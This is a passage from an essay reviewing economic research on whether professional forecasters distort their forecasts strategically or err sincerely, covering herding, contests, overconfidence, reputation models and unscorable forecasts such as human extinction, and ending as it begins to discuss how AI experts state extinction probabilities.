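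Analysts may still herd. For poor signals alone to explain a ratio of 10, the noise in those signals would need 99 times the variance of the prior. Without herding, common shocks or shared mistakes would have to explain much of the gap, and Guedj and Bouchaud's data don't separate these from copying.

*How does informational heterogeneity affect the quality of forecasts?* (Gualdi and De Martino, 2009) simulates 1,000 forecasters who learn from experience whether to use their own information or average it with the guesses of ten others. The ratio, which the paper calculates from squared quantities, rose to about 5 when some forecasters were much better informed than others. The simulation shows that herding can produce a high ratio, but it doesn't rule out other causes. The paper also cites an estimate by Krishnan, Lim and Zhou (2006) that around 75% of analysts tend to herd and about 10%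 do the opposite. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the results of Bernhardt and colleagues.

A newer paper, *Do financial analysts herd?*, makes more convincing use of the spread of forecasts by looking at how it changes with the number of analysts. In its model, more competitors bring forecasts closer together if each analyst wants to be near the others, and push them apart if each wants to be different. A natural experiment, in which events outside the researchers' control changed the conditions analysts faced, gave strong evidence of an incentive to herd. Poor signals alone wouldn't produce this result, because they give no reason for the spread to shrink when another analyst arrives. The test shows whether analysts push each other's forecasts together or apart, but not whether their published forecasts end up closer to the consensus than their honest ones.

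### Conforming newcomers and exaggerated averages

Young analysts can face pressure to conform even if the average forecast exaggerates the analyst's disagreement with the consensus. Hong and colleagues compared newcomers with established analysts, while Bernhardt and colleagues compared published forecasts with honest ones. A newcomer's forecast can be closer to the consensus than a veteran's and still be further from it than her honest estimate.

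In the earlier example of mixed motives, where the honest forecast was 3, a veteran who cares only about the contest publishes 3.24, and a newcomer who gives her reputation 9% of the total weight publishes 3.14. Concern for her reputation moves the newcomer's forecast toward the consensus, but because of the contest it is still farther from the consensus than her honest forecast.

Alternatively, newcomers may really herd, and veterans may exaggerate enough to outweigh them. The newcomer would publish 2.73 if she gave her reputation a third of the weight. If half the forecasts were like hers and half came from veterans, the average would be 2.99, almost exactly the honest forecast. The average would look exaggerated if veterans published more of the forecasts, or if fewer newcomers cared that much about their reputations. Researchers could distinguish this case from the previous one by applying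 Bernhardt and colleagues' test to newcomers separately.

Young analysts may be more conservative than veterans without caring more about their reputations. Marinovic and colleagues, following Avery and Chevalier (1999), suggest that the young are conservative because they are still unsure of their own ability. If so, experience should matter mainly by teaching analysts about their own ability, and a few good years could make even a junior analyst bold. Clement and Tse's finding that boldness increases with past accuracy as well as experience fits this account, but it also fits the simpler one that a good record makes a mistake less dangerous.

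## Are the distortions strategy or sincere error?

A forecaster who overrates her own information can publish the same number as one who exaggerates to win a prize. In the running example, the forecaster's honest forecast is 3%, but she publishes 3.24% in a contest. If she wrongly believes her signal has a precision of 1.62 instead of 1, 3.24% is her sincere forecast. Either way, she fails the orthogonality test in the same direction. By the same arithmetic, the *Business Week* economists could have been sincere if they thought their signals were 2.4 times as precise as they were.

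A private bet would distinguish the two, because the contestant would bet on 3% and the overconfident forecaster would bet on 3.24%. The difference also matters for improving forecasts, because hiding forecasters' names might stop them from exaggerating for effect but wouldn't correct someone who believes her own number.

Forecasters may also start from different priors. Suppose one economist's model has growth tending toward 3% and her colleague's has it tending toward 2%. After the same signal of 4%, they honestly forecast 3.5% and 3%. A researcher who assumes that both started from 2% will conclude that the first economist gave her signal too much weight. One clue is that her forecast will be half a point above her colleague's every year, whereas an exaggerator's would be higher than the colleague's after good news and lower after bad. Gemmi and Valchev cite Patton and Timmermann (2010),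 who argue that forecasters hold different views of where the economy settles in the long run. Disagreement alone is therefore weak evidence for any particular explanation, and *Heterogeneous Expectations among Professional Forecasters* (Conrad and Lahiri, 2024) reviews several competing theories of it.

### Copying the habits of good forecasters

In *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased?*, Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996) tried to distinguish strategy from error using the Treasury bill forecasts mentioned earlier, in which more than half of a typical departure from the previous month's consensus was a mistake. They started from the observation that many forecasters predict the same quantity repeatedly before it is known, so clients can learn something about a forecaster from the pattern of her predictions without waiting for the outcome.

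Suppose good forecasters rarely revise much because their first forecasts are already close. A mediocre forecaster who learns that her first forecast was far off then has a reason to revise it too little, since a large revision would suggest that she is less skilled. If good forecasters were instead known for bold early moves, she would have a reason to move too far. In either case, she compromises between being accurate and appearing skilled, so her forecasts should be biased in the direction typical of skilled forecasters.

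Ehrbeck and Waldmann found that forecasts were biased in directions typical of forecasters with large errors, whereas a forecaster trying to look skilled would imitate accurate ones. They rejected their strategic models and concluded that the evidence was consistent with behavioural explanations, in which forecasters make sincere mistakes.

I think people often read too much into this result. It is evidence against the theory that forecasters want to seem accurate before the outcome is known, but it doesn't rule out the contest theory, in which forecasters accept larger errors on average for a better chance of winning. If some forecasters care more about the prize than others, those who exaggerate most will also have the largest errors, and everyone's bias will point in the direction typical of inaccurate forecasters.

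### Individuals overreact while their average underreacts

The debate revived when macroeconomists began using surveys to study how people form expectations. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015) found that when the consensus forecast rose from one survey to the next, the outcome tended to be higher still, so the average forecaster seemed to respond too little to news. Bordalo, Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, ran the same test on individuals. For most of the variables they studied, when a forecaster raised her own forecast, the outcome tended to fall short of it.

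Broer and Kohlhas report both patterns in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, using the same inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1970 and 2020. On average, individual forecasters overshot by 0.20 points for each percentage point they raised their forecasts, while the consensus fell short by 1.12 points for each point it rose.

These results are compatible because no forecaster sees the others' signals. When growth is 4%, a group of contestants forecasts only 3.24% on average, even though each gives her own signal too much weight. Someone who saw all the signals would forecast close to 4%. The consensus's underreaction is therefore not evidence of irrationality, since an honest group's average is even further below 4%. Individual overreaction is harder to excuse, because each forecaster knows her own revision and could have made a smaller one.

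Bordalo and colleagues took the overreaction as evidence of a bias in how people form beliefs. In their theory of diagnostic expectations, forecasters sincerely overreact to the latest news. Another possible explanation is noise. Gemmi and Valchev describe an argument by Juodis and Kučinskas (2023) that errors in the recorded forecasts can produce the pattern by themselves. If a slip makes someone's forecast half a point too high, her revision is also half a point too high, and she overshoots by the same amount. When Gemmi and Valchev removed outliers more strictly, the overreaction came much closer to zero.

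Broer and Kohlhas then tested which news forecasters overreact to by checking whether errors in inflation forecasts were related to public information. Forecasters overreacted to past inflation and to the previous quarter's consensus, but underreacted to changes in the unemployment rate and the exchange rate. A general tendency to overreact can't explain this mixture. Broer and Kohlhas argue that the leading strategic theories can't either, because they imply that forecasters either make the best use of public information, given their private information, or overreact to everything.

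Their explanation is that forecasters are overconfident in two ways. They think their information is better than it is, and also better than other people's. The first mistake makes them revise too much. The second distorts how they read public signals such as the consensus, which are made up of other people's judgments. A forecaster who thinks her colleagues know little will tend to ignore the consensus. But she will also expect them to react weakly to news, so when the consensus does move, she will infer big news. If it rises by half a point and she believes her colleagues move only a quarter of the way toward any news, she infers news of two points. If they really move halfway, the news was only one point. She underreacts or overreacts to the consensus depending on which effect is stronger.

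Broer and Kohlhas also report more direct evidence for both kinds of overconfidence. It combines the probabilities that survey respondents give for ranges of outcomes, alongside their single forecasts, with data on what people think others expect. But strategy can also affect how certain people say they are. In Radzevick and Moore's experiments, advisers became more overconfident when they had to compete for customers.

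Another of their results is hard to reconcile with a theory based on publicity. They split the survey's respondents into financial firms and others, which they describe as large private-sector firms. The overshoot per point of revision was nearly the same in both groups, at 0.377 for the financial firms and 0.379 for the rest. A publicity motive should make large companies exaggerate less than financial firms, and in the *Blue Chip* data they did stay closer to the consensus.

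### Public news and private news

Gemmi and Valchev designed a test that treats news everyone has seen differently from news that only one forecaster has. In their model, a forecaster chooses her published forecast *f* to make the following as small as possible on average:

(f − x)² − λ·(f − f̄)²

Here *x* is the outcome and *f̄* is the consensus. The first term penalises errors. The second rewards distance from the consensus if λ is positive and closeness to it if λ is negative. If λ is zero, the forecaster reports honestly.

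A forecaster who wants to stand out gets little help from information that her rivals share, because their forecasts already reflect it. She therefore gives too much weight to her own signal and too little to public news. If the running example also includes a public signal with a precision of 1, such as an official early estimate of growth, an honest forecaster gives a third of the weight to each of the prior, the public estimate and her own signal. A forecaster with λ at 0.5 gives half the weight to her own signal and a quarter to each of the other two.

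The table compares her with two sincere forecasters. One overreacts to all news, giving each signal 40% of the weight and the prior only 20%. The other thinks her own signal is twice as precise as it is.

| Forecaster | Own signal 4%, public estimate 2% | Own signal 2%, public estimate 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Overreacts to all news | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Wants to stand out | 3 | 2.5 |
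| Overrates her own signal | 3 | 2.5 |

Underreaction to public news therefore counts against diagnostic expectations and similar theories. It doesn't count against overconfidence, since the last two rows are identical. They would match with other numbers too, because in the one-period version of the model, a forecaster with a given λ behaves exactly like a sincere one who overstates the precision of her signal by a factor of 1/(1 − λ). In slides for an October 2023 conference, Gemmi and Valchev acknowledge that overconfidence could also explain the result.

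For their public signal, they used the consensus from the previous quarter's survey, which all respondents can see by the time they answer the next one. They measured it as a surprise, meaning the gap between that consensus and the forecaster's own previous forecast. These are some of their results for forecasts three quarters ahead:

| Quantity forecast | Overshoot per point of own revision | Shortfall per point of surprise in the consensus |
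|---|---|---|
| Real GDP growth | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Industrial production | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Ten-year Treasury rate | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Unemployment rate | −0.11 (not significant) | 0.44 |

The regression estimates both columns together, so each estimate holds the other factor fixed. The numbers in the right-hand column are positive and statistically significant for all 15 variables that Gemmi and Valchev studied, and they barely change under a stricter rule for removing outliers.

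Noise of the kind Clements described could produce some of this pattern. In a simple case, all forecasters have the same honest forecast but each adds a random error every quarter. If someone was half a point too high last quarter and is right this quarter, she has revised down by half a point and the old consensus was half a point below her old forecast, yet she now makes no error. The regression can fit her case only if the numbers in the two columns offset each other, so pure noise would make them equal. In the data, the right-hand number is larger for every variable, so something else must be making forecasters discount the consensus.

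This appears to contradict Broer and Kohlhas, who found that forecasters overreact to the previous consensus. The two papers measure the consensus differently. Broer and Kohlhas use its level, while Gemmi and Valchev use the surprise, which is the gap between the consensus and the forecaster's own earlier forecast. A consensus of 3% is good news to someone who had forecast 2% and bad news to someone who had forecast 4%. When Gemmi and Valchev repeated the test with the level, they also found a mixture of overreaction and underreaction across variables. With the surprise, they found underreaction every time. Their test seems the better measure of how forecasters respond to news, though it doesn't affect Broer and Kohlhas's findings about unemployment or exchange rates.

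The basic model of standing out predicts no relationship when the regression includes only the surprise in the consensus and leaves out the forecaster's own revision, but the data show underreaction here too. Gemmi and Valchev say in their slides that matching this fact requires forecasters to have different priors. So even the main strategic account needs some sincere disagreement to fit the data.

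### Two attempts to rule out overconfidence

If forecasters exaggerate because they compete, people who don't compete should not exaggerate. Gemmi and Valchev tested this on the Greenbook, the forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepare for the Fed's policymakers, which are published about five years later. For 11 variables that also appear in the professional survey, they found little sign of overreaction to private news or underreaction to public news. For industrial production, the staff's forecasts fell short by 0.01 points per point of surprise in the consensus, compared with 0.79 in the professional survey.

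The paper names forecasts of government spending as the only exceptions, but its table contains another. For consumer price inflation, the shortfall was 1.11, which is statistically significant and larger than the professionals' 0.68. Some estimates are also imprecise, because there is only one Greenbook forecast per quarter. For GDP price inflation, the estimate of 0.39 (standard error 0.37) is compatible with both no bias and the professionals' 0.81.

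A larger problem is that many economists produce the Greenbook together. Gemmi and Valchev assume that these economists share their information, which justifies treating the result as one person's forecast. But when a group agrees on a forecast through discussion, its members' overconfidence and careless errors also tend to cancel out. The staff may be less biased than outside forecasters because they don't compete for publicity, or because they check each other's work.

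The other attempt compares two kinds of public information. A forecaster who wants to differ from her rivals should especially avoid the previous consensus, because it indicates what they will publish next. She has less reason to neglect the latest official figure for growth or inflation. Gemmi and Valchev found that forecasters did discount the consensus more than the official data, which fits their theory. The finding also fits half of Broer and Kohlhas's explanation, that forecasters believe their colleagues are poorly informed. A forecaster who believed this would have reason to discount the consensus but not the official data.

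An experiment might better distinguish strategy from sincere error. *Determinants of Professional Forecasting* (Hack, Pavlova and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) describes one with people who forecast quarterly German growth. A randomly chosen group learns what share of forecasters gave a lower number than theirs last time, and the researchers observe whether this changes their next forecast. If a forecaster learns that her number was close to the others' and then moves away from them, it would be hard to attribute the move to overconfidence alone. If a forecaster moves toward the others, she may be herding or she may have learned something from them.

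### How different would honest forecasts be?

Gemmi and Valchev also estimated what forecasters would have published if they hadn't wanted to stand out. They used a version of their model in which the economy changes gradually. For each variable, they chose λ and the quality of public and private signals so that the model matched three features of the survey data. λ averaged roughly 0.7 and ranged from 0.25 for business investment to 0.90 for state and local government spending. If overconfidence were the explanation instead, a λ of 0.7 in the one-period model would correspond to a forecaster who thinks her signal is more than three times as precise as it is.

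The estimates below are from Gemmi and Valchev's August 2023 working paper. In the 2026 version, published in the *Journal of Monetary Economics*, they again concluded that strategic incentives bias the surveys and showed how to correct for the bias. In each cell, the first number describes published forecasts, and the second describes the honest forecasts inferred using the model.

| Quantity forecast | Weight on new information | Squared error of the consensus | Spread of forecasters' errors |
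|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP growth | 0.56 / 0.49 | 0.78 / 1.14 | 0.92 / 0.41 |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.49 / 0.40 | 0.23 / 0.36 | 0.31 / 0.08 |
| Business investment | 0.48 / 0.43 | 4.12 / 5.30 | 7.38 / 6.01 |
| Top-rated corporate bond rate | 0.54 / 0.29 | 0.04 / 0.14 | 0.34 / 0.04 |

Honest forecasts would give less weight to new information for all 13 variables, by 20% on average. They would also make the consensus worse, increasing its squared error by between 26% and 275%. As in the contest, this is because the extra noise in individual strategic forecasts cancels when researchers average them. The working paper's introduction gives a narrower range, 30 to 100%, for the gain in precision.

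Inferred honest forecasts differ from one another much less than published ones for most variables, and hardly at all for government spending. The paper's measure of spread appears to be a variance, since its values are far too large to be the standard deviations it reports elsewhere. This makes the contrast look bigger than it would if spread were measured in percentage points. For GDP growth, the variance falls by 55%, but the typical distance between forecasters falls by only about a third.

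All of this assumes that forecasters are rational. The model leaves out overconfidence, so it attributes all excess weight on private signals to the wish to stand out. If forecasters are overconfident, the first number in each cell is what they believe, and the second is what they ought to believe.

The model also leaves unexplained much of the behaviour it was built to explain. For these 13 variables, the average shortfall per point of surprise in the consensus is 0.77 in the data and 0.21 in the fitted model. Gemmi and Valchev call their estimates conservative because forecasters neglect public information even more than the model implies. But a gap that large could equally mean that forecasters have some other reason to neglect it, such as faith in their own models.

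### Does it matter whether forecasters are named?

The patterns of underreaction and overreaction are essentially the same in the anonymous Survey of Professional Forecasters and in the *Blue Chip* survey, which names its forecasters. This suggests that the exaggeration is sincere, because strategic exaggeration should disappear when forecasters are anonymous.

Distortions in anonymous forecasts would be strong evidence of sincere error if forecasters prepared those forecasts separately from their public ones. The European Central Bank asked the forecasters in its own anonymous survey whether they did. Gemmi and Valchev report that in 2013, 82% said they submitted their latest available forecast and 18% said they prepared a new one. In 2008, fewer than 10% prepared a new one. If the existing forecast was shaded for clients, the anonymous answer will be shaded too. Marinovic and colleagues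 suggest that forecasters may also stay consistent because the survey's editor knows who they are and could notice if they told the public something different.

When forecasters submit existing forecasts to an anonymous survey, the anonymity is weak evidence that their answers are honest. The same caution applies to anonymous surveys about AI extinction if respondents have already taken a public position. The ECB's question doesn't establish that the existing forecasts were deliberately distorted, or even that they were published.

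This makes it harder to explain why Marinovic and colleagues found that anonymous US forecasts were more spread out than named ones. If everyone submits the same number to both kinds of survey, anonymity can't be the cause, and the difference must come from who answers or when. If people do change their answers, the wider spread of anonymous forecasts fits Croushore's guess that some named forecasters would shade toward the consensus, not the theory that they exaggerate to get noticed. Forecasters might also take less care over anonymous answers. Comparing the same people's answers to both surveys for the same quarter would help distinguish these explanations.

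### What happened when a committee lost its privacy

At the US central bank, the same people spoke first in private and then on the record. Its Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, had long recorded its meetings to help staff write the minutes. In 1993, under pressure from Congress, the committee acknowledged that transcripts of past meetings existed and began to release them with a five-year delay. Members who had thought they were talking only to colleagues now knew that the public would eventually read what each of them had said.

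*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) compares transcripts of the discussions before and after this change. It finds that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the policy that the chairman, Alan Greenspan, proposed. The paper examines what members said in the meeting as well as their formal votes, since a member can argue against a proposal and still vote for it.

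A fall in dissent after 1993 could have had other causes, such as a calmer economy or Greenspan's growing prestige. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) addresses this by comparing newcomers to the committee with experienced members. Everyone faced the same economy and chairman, but newcomers' reputations were less established, so they should have responded more strongly to publicity. The paper uses software that sorts speech by topic to measure how each member's contributions changed.

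"Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC" predicts a good and a bad effect of making the Federal Reserve committee's discussions public. Members might prepare more thoroughly, which the paper calls discipline, or avoid saying anything unusual, which it calls conformity. Newcomers showed signs of both. The paper also measures influence, roughly whether others later take up the topics a member raises, and on that measure discipline seemed to outweigh conformity. So publicity could have made members less willing to disagree but made what they did say more useful.

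The committee's experience is clearer evidence of strategic behaviour than most of the survey results, because publishing transcripts wouldn't suddenly change how overconfident members were. But the committee moved toward conformity, whereas Gemmi and Valchev find exaggeration. The incentives were different too. A committee has a chairman and has to reach a joint decision, and its members don't get press coverage for making the most accurate remarks.

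It also weakens one of the arguments for trusting the Greenbook. Gemmi and Valchev suggest that the five-year delay before publication reduces any incentive to shade the staff's forecasts. Committee members faced the same delay and still became more careful about what they said. If the Greenbook is free of strategic pressure, the better explanation is that its forecasts don't carry any individual economist's name.

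## What changes when the outcome will never be observed?

Everyone eventually learns how much the economy grew or what a company earned, so a forecaster who reports something other than her true estimate has to consider how it will compare with the outcome. If the outcome will never be observed, her audience can judge her only by what she says. In theory, the wish to look competent then leads her to report the prior if she is unsure of her own ability, but it can lead her to report a number far from the prior if she knows her ability.

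### Why the prior becomes the safest report

Marinovic and colleagues remark in passing that forecasters who cared only about their reputation would always report the prior if nobody could observe the outcome, because that would hide the noise in their signals. In the running example, the prior mean for growth is 2%, the forecaster's signal is 4% and her honest forecast is 3%. Clients who believe her forecast is honest can infer her signal from it. If they will never learn what growth was, they can compare that signal only with the prior mean. A signal far from 2% may mean that growth is unusual or that the signal is poor. The further it is from 2%, the larger the error clients should expect in it.

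| Published forecast | Signal that trusting clients infer | Squared gap she expects, if clients will see growth | Squared gap clients expect, if they won't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (her raw signal) | 6 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 (honest) | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 (the prior) | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The gap is between the inferred signal and growth. Her best forecast is 2.5 if clients will see growth and 2 if they won't.

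The third column applies only to a forecaster with a signal of 4. A forecaster with a signal of 0 would want clients to infer a low signal, so clients who will later see actual growth can believe at least the direction of a forecast. The last column is the same for every signal, so every forecaster wants to publish the same number, and clients who understand this learn nothing from it.

In *Professional Advice*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (1999) prove a version of this result. If the evaluator sees only what the expert says, and the prior leans toward one side, the expert's advice conveys no information in any equilibrium of their model. The same is true if everyone knows the outcome before the expert speaks. An expert's credibility depends on evidence that has yet to arrive, because experts who know different things expect different evidence.

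The running example doesn't meet the condition about the prior, because its bell curve is symmetric. Clients would think equally well of a forecaster who said "above 2" and one who said "below 2", so she could truthfully report the direction without hurting her reputation, though she would gain nothing by it. For an event that almost everyone considers unlikely, the prior leans to one side and this exception doesn't apply. Ottaviani and Sørensen also mention a 1996 model by Brandenburger and Polak in which the evaluator never sees the outcome but experts still convey some information, because they choose at random between equally attractive messages.

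Valsecchi notes that results like this, in which listeners ignore everything an expert says, are hard to reconcile with how widely people use experts. One likely reason for the mismatch is that most people are somewhat reluctant to say what they don't believe. Suppose the forecaster's penalty for dishonesty is 1 unit per squared point of difference between her published and honest forecasts, and her reputational penalty is 0.12 units per squared point of the gap in the table. In equilibrium, she publishes 2.6 if clients will see growth and 2.86 if they won't.

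So she can be more honest when clients will never see growth. The table suggests why, since moving from 3 to 2.5 reduces the gap by 1 if clients will see growth, but by only 0.75 if they won't. Without an outcome, she has a reason to go all the way to 2, but the first steps away from honesty gain her less. She will still go to 2 if she cares only about her reputation, but if she also cares about honesty, she may stop sooner than she would if clients were going to see growth.

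### When boldness looks like talent

*Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) reaches the opposite conclusion about a manager who makes a series of investment decisions on one project and wants to look like a fast learner. At first he exaggerates his own information. Later, he becomes too conservative and won't change his investments when he learns something new.

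As Marinovic and colleagues point out, the market judges this manager only by his actions and never by the outcome. Unlike the forecaster who retreats to the prior, he is assumed to know how precise his information is, and this assumption reverses the result.

If a forecaster doesn't know how good her signals are, she gives a signal the same weight whether she is able or weak. Clients can then infer from an extreme forecast only that she had an extreme signal, and weak forecasters have more of those. A forecaster who knows how good her signals are gives poor ones less weight, so if her forecast is still extreme, the signal was probably good.

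An earlier example had equal numbers of able and weak forecasters. The able ones had signals three times as precise as the prior, and the weak ones had signals a third as precise as the prior. The table shows the probability a client should give to a forecaster being able, depending on what he thinks her number represents.

| Number she states | If he takes it for her raw signal | If he takes it for her honest forecast, made knowing her own precision |
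|---|---|---|
| 2% | 63% | 37% |
| 3% | 57% | 69% |
| 4% | 39% | 99% |

In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen study experts who know their own ability and will be judged against an outcome. These experts lean toward the prior if listeners expect them to report their signals, and exaggerate if listeners expect their considered forecasts.

The manager's later stubbornness has a similar explanation. Suppose each forecaster receives a second signal, as precise as her first, and honestly revises her forecast. Able forecasters start further from 2%, with a standard deviation of 0.87 points against 0.5 for weak ones. But they then revise less, typically by 0.33 points against 0.39, because they already knew more. A client who saw only the revision should think there is a 54% chance that the forecaster is able if she changed nothing, and a 24% chance if she moved by a full point. A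 weak forecaster who wants to look able should therefore start far from 2% and then leave her forecast unchanged.

In the model, the manager knows that he should change course but doesn't, because a change would make him look slow. From outside, this could look like self-deception, and Prendergast and Stole relate it to the reduction of cognitive dissonance, in which people adjust their beliefs to fit what they have already done.

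An investor can lose money on a bad investment, but a forecaster faces no penalty for a bold forecast that nobody will score. Weak forecasters can therefore copy the boldest ones, and once clients realise this, they should stop treating boldness as a sign of ability. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that when the outcome will be observed, experts who know their own ability can always convey some information, even when the prior is strong. Only the most able are confident enough to contradict the prior, and they keep some credit for that confidence even if they turn out to be wrong. If the outcome will never be observed, a weak expert can contradict the prior just as safely.

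An unscored forecaster who cares only about her reputation therefore ends up with little credibility, whether or not she knows how good she is. If an audience still believed her, she would say what everyone expects if she didn't know her own ability, and something startling if she did.

Real forecasters only partly know their own ability. Marinovic and colleagues think that the exaggeration would persist if the market learned a little about the outcome, and that the conservatism in their own model would persist if forecasters knew a little about their precision. Lamont's economists became bolder with age, not more rigid, and Ehrbeck and Waldmann rejected a model in which forecasters imitate the revisions of skilled colleagues. But the outcomes in both studies eventually became known, so the field evidence doesn't settle whether exaggeration or conservatism describes people better when there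 is no outcome.

### Slanting toward what the audience already thinks

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) models readers who are unsure how good a newspaper is. These readers reasonably think better of the newspaper when its reports match what they already expect, so a newspaper that wants a reputation for quality slants its reports toward those expectations. The slant can leave everyone worse off, and the model predicts less of it when readers receive independent evidence of the truth.

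A made-up case shows how much evidence it might take. Half of all newspapers are good ones, which always learn correctly whether a boom or a slump is coming, and the other half do no better than a coin toss. No newspaper knows which kind it is. The newspaper in this case has evidence of a slump, and its readers trust it. The middle columns show the probability readers will give to its being a good newspaper if they never learn the truth.

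| Readers' prior probability of a boom | If it reports a boom | If it reports a slump | Chance of readers learning the truth needed to keep it honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | none |
| 60% | 55% | 44% | 31% |
| 70% | 58% | 38% | 71% |
| 80% | 62% | 29% | even certainty isn't enough |

When readers' prior for a boom is 60%, the newspaper thinks a slump is twice as likely as a boom, but it will still report a boom if readers have less than a 31% chance of finding out what happened. The stronger their prior, the higher that chance must be for the newspaper to report honestly. If the prior is above 75%, the newspaper won't report honestly even when readers are certain to find out. The same was true of the expert with two possible signals who expected to be judged against the outcome.

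The relevant prior is the audience's, which may differ from the expert consensus. Two newspapers with the same evidence would slant it in opposite directions if one newspaper's readers expected a boom and the other's expected a slump. Each group of readers would think their own newspaper was the better one.

### Admitting that nobody knows

Sometimes no expert could know the answer to a question. In *I Don't Know*, Backus and Little (2020) ask when experts will admit this. Their running example is an environmental agency deciding how strictly to regulate a chemical that may be harmful. A competent expert learns the answer if the scientific literature contains one, and otherwise learns that the question is unanswerable. An incompetent expert learns neither the answer nor whether there is one.

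The agency would like experts to say "I don't know" when they are incompetent or the question is unanswerable. But this answer makes an expert look worse, since incompetent experts would always have to give it.

Suppose half of experts are competent, one question in five is answerable, and the chemical is as likely to be harmful as not. If the agency believes that experts are honest, this is the probability an expert can expect it to put on his being competent:

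| What the agency later learns | He says "I don't know" | He guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% | 100% |
| Whether the chemical is harmful | 44% | 72% |
| Whether the question was answerable (incompetent expert) | 40% | 20% |
| Whether the question was answerable (competent expert who found no answer) | 50% | 0% |

Without any check, an expert always does better by guessing than by admitting he doesn't know. Guessing is still better if people later learn whether the chemical is harmful. A right guess makes him look competent, and a wrong one leaves him with the same 44% as an honest admission, because it proves only that he didn't know, and a competent expert might not have known either.

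Learning whether the question was answerable helps much more. A competent expert can't guess the answer to an unanswerable question any better than an incompetent one, but he knows it is unanswerable, so he can say so and expect the agency to agree later. The incompetent expert is also better off admitting ignorance here, because the agency will probably discover that nobody could have known. He has more reason to guess when more questions are answerable. If half of them were, he would guess about half the time.

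This is encouraging for questions whose outcome nobody will observe, because people can sometimes judge whether the evidence could support an answer without knowing the answer. Backus and Little suggest consulting several experts, or asking someone with general training in research methods to assess which claims are credible. That person could still be wrong about what is knowable, and would also have a reputation to protect.

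The experts in Backus and Little's model know whether they are competent, as the manager in Prendergast and Stole's does, and they claim too much when there is no check. In the equilibrium with no check, the agency stops believing anything they say. This result assumes that the expert doesn't care whether the agency makes a good decision, a premise Backus and Little call extreme. It also assumes that experts with identical incentives behave identically, which rules out an expert who tells the truth because he wouldn't gain anything by lying.

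In this model, saying "I don't know" has the same effect as stating the prior, because either way the agency keeps its earlier belief. A forecaster who repeats the prior may therefore be hiding a signal that contradicts it or admitting that she has none.

### True statements that sound biased

Experts may also want people to think them impartial. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) considers an adviser who has useful information and the same goals as the decision-maker. The decision-maker suspects that some advisers favour one decision regardless of the facts. The adviser then has a reason to lie when the truth is what a biased adviser would say. If the adviser cares enough about her reputation, she conveys no information.

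An adviser may mislead a decision-maker for unselfish reasons. If he thinks she is biased, he will ignore her advice on later questions, and she wants to be useful to him then.

Suppose one investment adviser in five wants to get rid of her firm's surplus shares and always says "buy". The rest are honest and say "buy" half the time. A client who hears "buy" should put the chance that his adviser is biased at 33%, and a client who hears "don't buy" should put it at zero. An honest adviser who has found a good share may therefore keep quiet about it. As more honest advisers do so, "buy" increasingly comes from the biased ones and sounds even more suspicious.

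Letting the client see the outcome would hardly help an honest adviser. Suppose honest advisers are right three times in four. The client's suspicion after hearing "buy" then falls to 25% if the share does well and rises to 50% if it does badly. An honest adviser who thinks the share has a 75% chance of doing well expects suspicion to average 31% if she says "buy", barely below the 33% she would face if the client never found out. Saying "don't buy" would still reduce it to zero.

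Advisers who want to avoid seeming biased will steer away from whatever their audience thinks a biased person would say. That may be the conventional view or an unusual one, so this can move them towards an extreme or towards the prior. Advisers whose audiences have different suspicions will avoid saying different things, even when those things are true.

### When only survivors can settle the score

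Extinction differs from other unobserved outcomes because people could observe that it hasn't happened. If humanity survives past some date, those alive can look up what forecasters said about it, but if humanity dies out, nobody remains to give or receive a reward for a correct warning.

Suppose a forecaster believes extinction has a 10% chance. A penalty equal to the squared gap between her stated probability and the outcome would normally make reporting 10% her best strategy, but nobody can collect the penalty after an extinction.

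| Stated probability | Expected penalty if someone always collects it | Expected penalty if only survivors collect it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.100 | 0 |
| 10% (honest) | 0.090 | 0.009 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.225 |

A forecaster who is penalized for inaccuracy only if humanity survives does best to say 0%, whether she believes the probability of extinction is 1% or 99%. Readers could therefore learn nothing about her belief from her stated probability. Changing the scoring formula wouldn't help if it still rewarded accuracy, because 0% is always the most accurate forecast when humanity survives.

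A private bet has the same flaw. Someone who bets on extinction can't collect her winnings, so she has no reason to bet, however worried she is.

The problem is smaller for a catastrophe that some people would survive. If *p* is the probability she believes and *q* is the chance that someone could still settle the score after a catastrophe, her best report is

r = qp / (qp + 1 − p)

If she believes 10% and *q* is one half, she should report 5.3%. A reader who knew *q* could recover the 10%. Her report falls toward zero as *q* does, and when *q* is zero, the reader can no longer recover her belief. Including survivable catastrophes in the event would therefore make the forecast easier to score, but its probability would then cover more than extinction.

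Reputation, like the formal score, can favour low forecasts of extinction. If humanity survives past the forecast date, people may mock a forecaster who gave extinction a high probability, but if she was right, no one will be left to credit her. Survival is only weak evidence against a forecast of 10%, which gave survival a 90% chance, but a forecaster who worries that critics will overlook this may still prefer to have said 1%.

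A forecaster's warning may also change the outcome. *Reputation without a Control Group* (2026) describes a related model, *Endogenous Vindication* by Lukyanov and Vlasova, in which an expert's reputation affects how hard people work to carry out her advice, and so how much they can learn about her from the result. If people believe a warning and remove the danger, their survival doesn't show that the warning was wrong, because nobody can see what would have happened if they had ignored it.

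The pull toward zero affects only forecasters who expect someone to judge them later. A forecaster who will be dead by the date in question is influenced instead by how her number sounds to people today. Scoring forecasters against one another's answers would at least reward or penalise them while they are alive.

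## What does an AI expert gain or lose by naming a high or a low probability of extinction?

Nobody will score an expert's probability of extinction against the outcome, so people can only judge the expert by how the number sounds to them now. An AI expert may care about the opinions of employers, academic peers, safety researchers, funders, journalists and legislators, and these groups expect very different numbers.

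### One number for several audiences
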